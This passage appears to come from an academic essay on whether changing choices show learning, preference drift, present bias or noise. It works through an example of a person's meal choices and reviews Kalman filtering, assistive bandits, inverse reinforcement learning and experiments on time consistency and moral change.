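Dietrich and List think fundamental preferences do change, and they propose a mechanism. A person ranks options by those of their properties that currently matter to her, which they call motivationally salient. After having gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. In another example, a person chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks sweet and healthy together highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. She prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one when only health is salient, and the reverse when only sweetness is. Her preference between the two cakes changes even though she has learned nothing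 about cakes and her underlying ranking of combinations of properties stays the same.

A defender of stable tastes could try to redescribe this as learning by treating each cake as a gamble over more finely described outcomes, with the person's probabilities changing as information arrives. Dietrich and List say that this works for some changes of preference but not in general, for three formal reasons. First, a Bayesian must already have given some probability to everything she later comes to believe, so she can't have been unaware of a possibility. Second, she must be consistent over time, so she has no reason to restrict her own later choices, whereas a recovering alcoholic may refuse to enter a bar because he knows that seeing wine would make him want to drink. Third, information only ever narrows down the possibilities, so she can't keep switching back and forth between two preferences.

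The last reason is weaker than the other two. Learning can make a person switch back and forth if the facts keep changing, as when a restaurant hires a good cook and then loses him. Dietrich and List allow for this, adding that the defender could escape by accepting a combinatorial explosion in the number of possibilities the person has to consider. But that explosion need not burden the person much, because she can keep up with a changing fact by remembering a single number, as the next example shows.

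They also show that their account can be rewritten with stable preferences, if these are preferences over the options as the person perceives them. In that version, her perception changes. They think the choice between the two versions is partly a matter of taste, and that psychology may have to decide it.

### The learner and the habit-former

Suppose Alice eats with colleagues every evening and they tell her what they think of the two meals. Let x_t be how much higher they rate fast food than the other meal on evening t, on the same scale as Δ. Consider two versions of Alice.

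The first Alice is a learner. She treats her colleagues' opinions as evidence about how good the local fast food is, and keeps an estimate m_t, which she updates each evening:

m_{t+1} = m_t + K_t(x_t − m_t)

She moves her estimate toward the opinion by a fraction K_t, called the gain, of the gap between them. She orders fast food with probability σ(m_t), and her reward function never changes.

The second Alice is a habit-former. She is not trying to work anything out. Her taste u_t simply moves towards whatever she is exposed to:

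u_{t+1} = u_t + α(x_t − u_t)

She orders fast food with probability σ(u_t), and u_t is part of her reward function.

If K_t equals α every evening and m_t and u_t start at the same value, they stay equal, and both Alices order fast food with the same probability every evening. This is true for any sequence of opinions, so an experimenter couldn't tell the two apart by giving Alice new colleagues. An observer who can't hear the colleagues can infer even less, because either equation can reproduce any sequence of probabilities if the unseen opinions are chosen to fit.

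Whether K_t can equal a constant depends on what the learner believes. Let V be the variance of the noise in one evening's opinion, and let P_t be the variance of her uncertainty just before she hears it. The best gain is

K_t = P_t/(P_t + V)

and her remaining uncertainty afterwards is K_t·V. This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings. If she believes that the quality of the food is fixed, she starts the next evening with P_{t+1} = K_t·V, which gives K_{t+1} = K_t/(1 + K_t). A gain of 1/2 is followed by 1/3, then 1/4, and so on towards zero. Each new opinion counts for less because she already has more of them to set against it.

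Now suppose she believes that the quality drifts at random, with variance W from one evening to the next. Her uncertainty grows by W overnight, so P_{t+1} = K_t·V + W. The gain no longer falls to zero. It settles where

K²/(1 − K) = W/V

For K = 0.3, the left side is 0.09/0.7, or about 0.13. A learner who thinks the quality varies this much therefore ends up with the same equation as a habit-former whose α is 0.3. If her uncertainty starts at its settled level, the two match from the first evening. If it starts at P_1 = V, they nearly match within a week.

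| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, quality fixed | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Learner, quality drifts | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Habit-former | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In Alice's three months, ignoring noise, suppose that her estimate or taste starts at −1 and that her colleagues rate fast food at −1 for the first thirty evenings. She then changes jobs, and her new colleagues rate it at +1. With a gain of 0.3, her estimate or taste is close to +1 well before the end of the second month, and she orders fast food 73% of the time throughout the third. We can't tell whether she has learned that the food is good or has acquired a taste for it. A learner who believed that the quality was fixed would change her mind more slowly after a month of unfavourable opinions. She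 would order fast food about 50% of the time at the start of the third month and about 58% at the end.

### Testing for a shrinking gain

A gain that shrinks with experience is therefore some evidence of learning. Computer scientists use the same fact when they design learning algorithms. Rawat and Rust describe Q-learning, in which an agent adjusts its estimate of each action's value by a fraction (the gain) of the latest prediction error. The estimates are guaranteed to converge if the agent keeps trying every action and the gain shrinks to zero slowly enough, as 1/t does. An algorithm that tracks a changing quantity needs a constant gain, so the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* uses one.

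But if the gain stays constant, Alice could be either a habit-former or a learner who thinks that the world changes. If it shrinks, we can conclude that she is learning only by assuming that a habit-former's tastes don't become less malleable as she gets used to her surroundings.

An observer could also check whether her gain is the right size. If the observer can tell from the colleagues' opinions that the quality hardly changes, so that W/V is really 0.01, a well-informed learner would have a gain of about 0.1, and 0.3 would look too high. But she may still be learning rather than forming a habit, if she believes that restaurants change more than they do. Changing the noise might be a better test. A learner should pay less attention to colleagues who keep contradicting themselves, and if V doubles, her gain should eventually fall from 0.30 to about 0.22. A habit-former has no such reason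 to respond less, although inconsistent exposure might happen to form weaker habits.

### Testing whether revisions are predictable

Another test comes from the logic of Bayesian belief. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate ought to raise it today. So whatever a Bayesian learner knows now, the revision she expects to make next is zero:

E[m_{t+1} | what she knows at t] = m_t

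This also holds for a drifting quality, as long as she doesn't expect it to drift in a particular direction. In the update rule, her expected revision is K_t times the gap between the opinion she expects to hear and her present estimate. She expects her colleagues to agree with her on average, so the gap is zero.

A habit-former can predict how her taste will change. If her taste is −1 and she knows that her new colleagues rate fast food at +1, she can work out that her taste tomorrow will be −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4. A learner who knew in advance what the colleagues would say, and trusted them, would already have changed her estimate.

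The test depends on what Alice herself could predict. An outsider who had met the new colleagues could predict two weeks of upward revisions whether she was learning or forming a habit, so a steady rise in her fast-food orders is not evidence against learning. To apply the test, we need to know what she expected. Researchers can ask people what they expect, and people's actions sometimes reveal it.

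Alice's instruction to her assistant is an action of this kind. If she had expected only to learn, she would have had no reason to want her later requests refused, since the later Alice would know everything the earlier one knew and more. Stigler and Becker accept a similar implication of stable tastes. They say that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the harm is better off than if somebody had kept him off the drug. So the instruction suggests that Alice expected something other than unbiased learning. But her expectation may have been wrong. She may have feared temptation and then received good news from her doctor.

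The test fails if Alice updates in a biased way, even when an observer knows everything she knew. Suppose the evidence justifies a gain of 0.3, but she uses only 0.15 because she is slow to change her mind. After an opinion that exceeds her estimate by 1, she raises the estimate by 0.15 instead of 0.3. The next opinion will therefore exceed her new estimate by 0.15 on average, and she will revise upwards again, by about 0.02. An observer can predict these revisions from the evidence, even though her tastes are fixed. Predictable revisions are therefore evidence against unbiased Bayesian learning, but they don't rule out biased learning.

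A habit-former can also pass the test. If α is 0.3 and the colleagues' opinions actually vary as the learner in the example assumes, then u_t always equals the best available estimate of the quality. Changes in the habit-former's taste are then as unpredictable as a perfect Bayesian's revisions.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Because preference drift and learning are so hard to tell apart, most researchers who study people who are still learning assume that the reward is fixed and examine what an observer could infer in that case. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) begin *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* by noting that people's preferences change with experience and time, but in their model the rewards stay the same and the person discovers them.

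A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. A player has to find the good ones by trying them. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and a robot pulls that arm or a different one. Only the person sees the payout. For Alice, the arms might be dishes, and each payout might be how much she enjoys the dish.

If the person already knows the payouts and only makes occasional slips, the robot can pull whichever arm she has asked for most often. Its expected total loss of reward is then finite, however long they play. Chan and colleagues prove that the same robot can fail permanently with a person who is learning. In their example, one arm has a known payout and the other an unknown one, and the person always asks for the arm that has done best so far. A few unlucky pulls can put her off the unknown arm even if it is the better one. She then keeps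 asking for the known arm and the robot keeps pulling it, so she never gets the evidence that would correct her. If she asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, a robot that allows for learning can avoid this by pulling every arm from time to time, but less and less often.

They then ran simulations with four arms and fifty rounds, in which each arm paid 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. The simulated people followed five learning strategies. The table's inference scores measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much probability density the robot gave to the true payouts after watching five requests. The score is 0 before watching, so a negative score means watching made the robot's estimate worse. The last two columns show how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

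| How the person learns | Inference, correct model | Inference, person assumed informed | Effect of help, correct model | Effect of help, person assumed informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
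| Favours arms she is unsure about, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal Bayesian strategy | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that a learner already knows what she likes made inference worse in all five cases, and in three of them the robot would have done better without watching her. Under that assumption, the robot's help did harm in all but one case. The near-optimal learner was worse off even when the robot had the right model, which Chan and colleagues attribute to their approximate method of training the robot. A wrong model of how the person learns can also do harm. Of the six robots they tested, only the one with the correct model helped the first person in the table.

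The person who gained most from help was one who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss, even though she never settles on the best arm by herself. The robot can infer from each of her requests whether the last pull produced a reward, so in theory it can do as well as if it saw the rewards directly. In the simulations, the pair lost 3.5 units of reward compared with always pulling the best arm, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2.

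This strategy would also reveal a change in the payouts, which Chan and colleagues did not study. If Alice were known to follow it, an observer could tell that she had stopped enjoying a dish, because she would keep switching away from it, but not whether her taste or the cook had changed. However, nobody knows that she follows it. These experiments used only simulated people, and Chan and colleagues name the lack of realistic human strategies as a major limitation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who dislike risk, and makes inference easier by letting the observer see directly how much each arm's payouts vary.

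### Inferring a reward from improvement

A related line of work infers the reward from how a learner's behaviour changes. Jacq and colleagues introduced this problem in 2019 as "learning from a learner". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees a series of policies, each an update of the one before, and looks for the reward function that would explain all the updates. The learner doesn't have to be an expert, because the observer assumes only that the updates are attempts to earn more reward.

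This can reverse what we infer about Alice. Let z be the log-odds that she orders fast food, so that p = σ(z), and let Δ* be how much more she would really enjoy it. Her average reward, relative to always eating the healthy meal, is p·Δ*. A gradient learner changes her behaviour in whichever direction raises this average fastest, so she changes z by

η·p(1 − p)·Δ*

where η is her learning rate. Suppose Alice goes from 27% to 40%, which takes z from −1 to −0.4. At 27%, p(1 − p) is about 0.2, so η·Δ* must be about 3. An observer who assumes that she is a gradient learner concludes that she prefers fast food and did so even in the first month. A standard Boltzmann model fitted to that month gives Δ = −1 and concludes the opposite.

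The observer learns only the product η·Δ*, so a large step could mean a strong preference or a fast learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learning rate is known and small. Its observer also has less information, because it sees only the agent's actions and must infer the policy behind each stretch of behaviour. Both methods assume a fixed reward, so if Alice's tastes were drifting towards fast food, they would treat the drift as progress towards something she had wanted from the start. With a fixed positive Δ*, a gradient learner would keep going until she ordered fast food almost every evening, so if Alice levels off at 73%, she isn't learning by this rule.

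*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer without knowing the learning rule exactly. It considers two broad assumptions about the learner, and the reward function is again fixed.

Under one assumption, the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero. An observer who always bets that her last choice was the best will then have almost as little regret as she does. But the observer may never find out how she values anything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with the example of a learner who always takes the same action. She may value only that action, or she may value all actions equally, in which case no choice could cause her regret.

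Under the other assumption, the learner is Boltzmann-rational with respect to an estimate of the reward that converges on the true reward. The observer can then infer the reward that would produce the overall frequency of each choice. The learner's early mistakes matter less as correct choices accumulate. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. This guarantee weakens if the learner almost never chooses some of the options.

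This works only because her estimate converges. If Alice chooses one of the meals 27% of the time in one month and 73% in another, her overall frequency is 50%, and the observer infers that she is indifferent between the meals, which was true in neither month. More data will correct this error if she is a learner whose estimate has now settled, but not if her tastes keep changing, because the average then has no fixed preference to converge to. The guarantee also doesn't cover the learner with a constant gain of 0.3, because the noise in each evening's opinion keeps her estimate moving, so her total error grows in proportion to time.

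Sheng and colleagues make the opposite choice and let the reward depend on history, so that an agent can become sated or tired. SWIRL, an earlier model of this type by Ke and colleagues (2025), treats each possible recent history as a separate state. With 127 locations, it needs 16,129 states to track just the last two. Sheng and colleagues use a neural network that doesn't need a separate state for each history, and they test it on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. But because a learner's beliefs also depend on her history, their model could misclassify Alice's learning as a switch of goals.

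| Work | Assumption about learning | Can the reward change? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The person follows a known bandit strategy | No |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* | Each visible policy improves on the last by a gradient-based update | No |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* | Gradient updates with a known, small learning rate | No |
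| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Average regret vanishes, or the person's estimate converges | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | None, since history affects behaviour through the active goal | Yes |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* | Gradient updates | Yes, in jumps |

Only the last of these allows a person to learn while her reward changes. The observer can follow both because the learning rule is fixed in advance, so each update is evidence about the reward at that moment. But fixing the rule brings back the problem with η·Δ*. If Alice began to learn twice as fast, her steps would double in size, and an observer who assumed a constant learning rate would conclude that she now cared twice as much about the difference between the meals.

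## Preference drift or error

Suppose Alice learned nothing between the first month and the third. Her share of fast-food orders rose from 27% to 73%, so either her tastes changed or she began to act against them more often. The temptation term b represents such errors, and so far it could take any value that fit the data. An observer can test a theory of a specific bias because it restricts the values b can take.

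### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. It would explain why Alice plans on Monday to have a salad on Tuesday, then orders a burger on Tuesday evening. In the most common model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of all future rewards by a factor κ, on top of any ordinary discounting. (Economists usually write this factor as β.) A κ of 1 means no bias, and a smaller κ means a stronger bias.

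Take the earlier numbers, in which Alice enjoys eating fast food more than the healthy meal by e = 2 and values a day of being well at h = 3. If she orders a day ahead, the meal and its after-effects both lie in the future. The factor κ then shrinks both equally and drops out of the comparison, assuming that it shrinks the noise in her choices too. If she orders on the evening itself, κ shrinks only the after-effects. The log-odds that she orders fast food are

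ordering ahead: e − h = −1

ordering on the evening: e − κh = 2 − 3κ

With κ = 1/3, the second value is +1, so Alice orders fast food 27% of the time when she orders ahead and 73% of the time when she orders on the evening. In the earlier notation, Δ is still −1 and the temptation term is b = (1 − κ)h = 2. If she used to order a day ahead and now orders when she is hungry, her tastes and her bias may not have changed. But if she always ordered on the evening, a constant present bias would have produced 73% in both months, so κ must have fallen for the rate to rise.

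*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gave an early method for inferring a bias and a preference together. Its simulated agents walk through a neighbourhood to find somewhere to eat, and may discount the future hyperbolically, which has much the same effect as a small κ. An agent who doesn't foresee the temptation may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop and give in, while one who does may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The observer assumes that the agent's tastes stay fixed, and uses Bayesian inference to find which combination of tastes and bias best explains the route.

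That assumption is harmless for a short walk, but not for three months of dinners. Suppose an observer has three kinds of data on Alice. When a burger wouldn't make her unwell, she orders it 88% of the time, so e = 2. When she orders a day ahead, she chooses fast food 27% of the time, so h = 3. When she orders on the evening itself, she chooses fast food 73% of the time, so κh = 1. If h is fixed, κ must be 1/3. But if the advance orders come from the first month and the evening orders from the third, h may have changed in between, and the observer learns only the product of κ and the new h.

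| κ | h in month 1 | h in month 3 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | She has no present bias and came to care less about being well |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2 | She has some bias and came to care a little less |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | She has a strong bias and cares as much as before |
| 1/4 | 3 | 4 | She has a stronger bias and came to care more |

All four rows produce exactly the same orders. In the last, Alice cares more about her health than she used to, and an observer who assumed that she had no bias would conclude that she cares a third as much. (All four also assume that e stayed at 2, which an observer would have to check again in the third month.)

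The data don't show what Alice would have ordered in the evening during the first month. She would have ordered fast food 73% of the time if she is present-biased and her tastes never changed, but 27% of the time if her tastes changed and she has no bias.

### Separating inconsistency from change

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran an experiment with this structure, using money instead of meals. He starts from three properties that a person's preferences over dated payments may have:

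- Stationarity: on any given day, the person's ranking of two payments stays the same if both are postponed by the same amount.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away the payments are, and not on the calendar date. Someone who would rather have $100 now than $105 in a week would make the same choice in a month's time.
- Time consistency: the person ranks two payments on fixed calendar dates in the same way whenever somebody asks.

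Halevy proves that any two of these imply the third. He assumes only that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of single payments on each date, not that she follows any particular formula for discounting. To see why the first two imply the third, suppose someone would take $100 today over $105 next week. By stationarity, today she also prefers $100 in four weeks to $105 in five. By time invariance, in four weeks she will prefer $100 immediately to $105 a week later. She therefore ranks those two payments the same way today and four weeks from now.

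Time invariance is close to an assumption that preferences haven't drifted. Many researchers question people only once, find that they are more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones, and infer that they will break their plans. This inference requires time invariance. Without it, people who violate stationarity can still keep every plan, and people who satisfy it can break theirs.

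Halevy's subjects were first-year students at the University of British Columbia, whose weekly tutorials let the experimenters return and pay them easily. Each student said how much money next week would persuade her to give up $100 now. She also said how much in week five would persuade her to give up $100 in week four, and in week four she answered the second question again. Her choices are stationary if her first two answers match, time-invariant if the first and third match, and time-consistent if the second and third match. In a second version of the experiment, the gap was five weeks and the experimenters didn't tell students in advance that they would choose again.

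| Properties the choices satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Only time invariance | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity | 21% | 20% |
| Only time consistency | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

Textbook present bias, in which preferences stay the same from month to month but favour whatever is immediate, belongs in the second row. In the main experiment, only three of the 12 students in that row were biased towards the present, compared with five of six in the second version. Twice as many students satisfied only stationarity. Their first answers looked perfectly regular, but they later changed their minds. Alice would also satisfy only stationarity if her tastes drifted and she had no present bias.

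But the row does not establish that anyone's tastes drifted. A student who ran short of cash by the fourth week would also become more impatient, and Halevy finds signs of this. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the two $100 lists that included immediate payments, and only four of them made time-invariant choices. Doubts about whether the experimenter would pay could likewise explain why some students' choices were consistent over time but not stationary. Even without the 25 most impatient students, 15 of the 53 with stationary choices were inconsistent over time.

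Noise is another possible explanation. A consistent student who made a random slip in only her last answer would fall in the row for stationarity only, and a slip in only her middle answer would put her in the row for time invariance only. When Halevy counts students as time consistent even if their answers differ by one $1 step, their share in the main experiment rises from 48% to 60%. Of the 61 students he first counted as inconsistent, 37 changed in the direction that present bias predicts, which is not significantly different from half.

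Gul and Pesendorfer, in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, use "changing tastes" for the kind of inconsistent behaviour that others attribute to bias. An Alice with κ = 1/3 acts just like an Alice who values a day of being well at 3 when she orders ahead and at 1 whenever dinner is imminent. We can't tell from her orders whether the second valuation is a mistake or a brief change in her reward function. Most observers would call it a mistake because it comes back every evening and she regrets it every morning, but that is a normative assumption.

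### What a broken plan can prove

Halevy's definitions assume that a person has a definite ranking on each date. Alice's tastes probably vary with how hungry or tired she is, and she may learn something between planning a meal and ordering it. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, ask when broken plans are evidence of inconsistency if tastes and information can change in these ways.

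In this setup, the researcher has very good data: the person's advance ranking of the options and the exact probability of each ranking she might have later. The data are consistent with a rational planner if we can assign each option a utility in every possible circumstance so that her later ranking follows the utilities for the circumstance she is in, and her advance ranking follows each option's average utility across circumstances. She must also know how likely each circumstance is.

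Suppose Alice always plans to have a salad but orders a burger on 73% of evenings. Suppose also that the burger is worth 1 more to her than the salad on those evenings, and the salad is worth 3 more on the other 27%. The burger's average advantage is then 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 3 = −0.08, so she is right to plan the salad if she doesn't know which kind of evening is coming. Planning the salad would still be right if she ordered the burger on 99% of evenings, as long as the salad were worth 100 more on the remaining 1%.

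Strack and Taubinsky's first theorem generalises this to options that lie along a line, such as how much of a task to do today. It assumes that later preferences are strict and single-peaked, meaning that the person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. If the researcher sees the whole advance ranking, the data rule out a rational planner only when the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and, with probability one, the opposite way later. If the researcher sees only part of the advance ranking, a cycle of such rankings can also rule out a rational planner. A second theorem adds the assumption that utility is strictly concave, so that each further step along the line brings a smaller gain or a larger loss. The only extra condition for consistency with a rational planner is then that the advance ranking is also single-peaked.

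When options have no natural order, as with a menu of several dishes, the data can also fail a test that compares lotteries over them. But the theorem for options along a line covers any choice between two meals, so Alice's plans would have to fail every time to prove anything. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans in which this happened. The version they published in 2026 keeps the conclusion.

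The lecture slides *Time Preferences* give a common reply, which is that changing tastes should push choices in random directions, whereas people's actual reversals often go the same way. In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did so when the snack arrived. Strack and Taubinsky reproduce this pattern with consistent people. On the day, everyone has a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is worth 5 more than the unhealthy one. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. Suppose 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel, and the rest do. Everyone in the first group plans the healthy snack, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 is negative, as do the 20% of the second group who know that they will be gorged. That makes 50% in advance and 20% on the day. About 30% of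 people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper gives 38% for the switchers, apparently overlooking those in the first group who turn out to be gorged.)

Assuming a particular form of bias does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, a person plans to split a task equally between two days. On the first day, people like her do 45% of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 12%. The researcher knows that the cost of effort rises as its square or its cube and wants to estimate κ. Each row of this table is based on a different assumption about what the person finds out after making the plan, and all of them fit the data exactly.

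| What the person finds out | κ if cost rises as the square | κ if cost rises as the cube |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both days are, independently | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard the second day is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard the first day is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the first day is, which partly carries over to the second | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| How hard the first day is, which the second day magnifies | 1.53 | 8.17 |

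A κ above 1 would mean a bias towards the future, so the same behaviour is compatible with both severe procrastination and its opposite. Researchers usually make the first row's assumption, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on κ.

One objection, which Strack and Taubinsky partly accept, is that the theorems allow absurd preferences, such as an occasional craving for salad a hundred times stronger than the usual craving for burgers. They extend their test to cases where researchers know something about the strength of preferences, and they think it unlikely to be a coincidence that most published reversals go towards immediate gratification. So a run of broken plans should make an observer more confident that Alice is present-biased, even though it can't prove that she is.

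People reveal how strongly they prefer an option if they can put a price on it. Suppose Alice would pay $1 in advance to have the salad rather than the burger. On the day, there is an 80% chance that she would pay $1 to have the burger instead, and a 20% chance that she would pay $5 to have the salad. On average, the salad is then worth only 20 cents more to her than the burger, so a consistent planner would not have paid $1 for it in advance. Strack and Taubinsky prove that such prices identify the ratio between advance and later valuations if the value of money adds to the value of the meal without interacting with it, and does not change between the two dates. The second condition is more likely to hold if she receives or pays the money much later.

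Pricing does not separate bias from preference drift, though. The test requires Alice to know in advance how often each kind of evening will occur. If her tastes have drifted unexpectedly, the average price she would pay on the day will also differ from the advance price, and she will fail the test without being biased. Even a plan that she breaks every time could result from such a change. These methods can distinguish present bias from fluctuations that a person expects, but they treat an unexpected lasting change in taste as inconsistency.

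Present bias would be easier to infer if it were a stable trait, because the same people would repeatedly revise their plans in the same direction. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports field experiments that included two sets of food decisions. According to Strack and Taubinsky, people's tendency to switch to less healthy food in one set correlated only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency in the other. They square these correlations and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation, which is probably too low. If both sets are equally noisy measurements of the same trait, the share that the trait explains is the correlation itself, or 20% to 33%. Either way, most of the variation comes from something else, such as passing tastes, new information or chance.

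Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests is evidence of what economists call demand for commitment. Strack and Taubinsky find that adding such data doesn't determine κ. Somebody who expects to be tempted may still refuse to commit because she wants to stay flexible, and people sometimes accept a commitment by mistake. Testing for the bias can be difficult even when a researcher assumes its general form. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show that data could pass an earlier test for quasi-hyperbolic consumers who foresee their own inconsistency even if the data didn't fit the model.

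### Noise alone

Random error is easier to rule out than systematic error, at least for Alice. In the Boltzmann formula, the probability that she orders fast food is σ(β·Δ), where β is again the reliability of her choices. Since β can't be negative, the probability can't exceed 50% when Δ is negative. Making her choices noisier moves the probability from 27% towards 50% but never past it, and making them less noisy moves it towards zero. A systematic bias can push the probability above 50% because it adds b to Δ instead of multiplying it.

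This argument assumes that every evening is alike. Suppose instead that Δ is +1 on three-quarters of evenings and −6 on the rest. If β rises from 0.2 to 5, her overall share of fast food goes from 47% to almost 75%, even though only the noise has changed. When her choices are very noisy, her strong preference on a few evenings affects the overall share more than her weak preference on the others.

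Still, a change in noise alone can't move her share from 27% to 73% if the mix of evenings stays the same. Suppose the third month was less noisy. In the first month, the evenings on which she prefers the healthy meal must lower her share by at least 23 points from 50%. With less noise, they would lower it by at least as much, so the other evenings would have to raise it by at least 46 points to reach 73%. The sizes of the two effects would then add up to at least 69 points, but they can't add up to more than 50, the total if she always chose what she preferred. If the third month was noisier, the same argument works in reverse.

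Smaller changes are more ambiguous. If Alice had gone from 27% to 40%, her β might have fallen from 1 to 0.41, her Δ might have risen from −1 to −0.41, or she might have acquired a temptation of 0.59. An assistant that saw only the change in her orders couldn't tell whether she had become careless or had started to mind fast food less.

### Changing answers about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such changes in real people. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, expected gain in life years and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients randomly reordered each time to make the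 repeats harder to recognise.

Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover this group. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and took about 22 minutes. The 132 people who completed all five sessions finished within about eight and a half days. This is a short time to look for moral change, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. They also note that medical professionals might decide differently from lay participants.

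When a case was repeated, participants departed from their own most frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more when the features were evenly divided.

A fixed preference with ordinary noise could produce these figures. With β at 1, someone who values one option about 1.4 more than the other will choose the lower-valued one 20% of the time, or 6% of the time if the difference is about 2.8. For comparison, someone who saw the same case six times and flipped a coin for each answer would depart from her most frequent answer about 34% of the time. The rate is below 50% because the most frequent answer always makes up at least half of the answers.

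Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just random noise, because people changed their answers more when a case was difficult, when they used more features and when they took longer to decide. The link with difficulty doesn't support that conclusion. They measure difficulty by how close a participant's estimated scores for the two patients are, and a Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed preference also randomly switches answers more often when the scores are close.

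An earlier study of the same kind of decision, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by Boerstler and colleagues, also found that people's judgments vary over time. It had fewer than 50 participants in each pool, according to Keswani and colleagues, and did less to examine how such variation affects AI models. Both studies found that individuals are least consistent on the cases that divide people most. Noise would produce this pattern too, if such cases are close calls for many people.

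Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. They then used the models from different sessions to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how much the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. The paper's text calls this correlation positive at one point, but the figure and the interpretation both make clear that it is negative. A fixed preference with a constant amount of noise would not produce this trend. But the correlation is weak, and it pools all participants, so part of it could arise if people who left longer gaps between sessions also answered less carefully.

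Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Session models | People | How they used the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on more at first, then on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many throughout |
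| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most, with changing weights |

Because the cut-offs are medians, about half of the participants count as unstable on each measure, however stable people are. The table therefore doesn't show how common moral change is, but it shows that the two kinds of instability tend to occur in the same people. The evidence that the last group changed its weights is also weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in a participant's weights. But that total is a sum of squared changes between sessions, so it can only rise, even if the estimated weights vary by chance.

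Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each participant's own answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on answers from all participants. With one of the personal models, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was similar with the other personal model. It was only 5 points with GPT-2, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal models in all four groups.

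Noise would also cause more errors, but constant noise would not make them increase over time. For the least stable group, errors did increase with the number of questions since training when the model had learned from the first, third or fourth session. (For the second session, the trend fell just short of significance.) But only one session came after the fourth, so that increase must have happened within a single sitting. Tiredness during a long series of questions seems a more natural explanation for it than a change in moral outlook.

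### Fatigue or a settled preference

The same problem affects the study's clearest trend, that the two groups with stable answers came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants might have grown mentally tired and saved effort by concentrating on the features that mattered most to them. Or they might have begun without settled views and formed them by making choices, a process psychologists call preference construction.

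These can lead to identical choices. Suppose a participant scores each patient as

2 × (life years gained) + w × (years on the waiting list)

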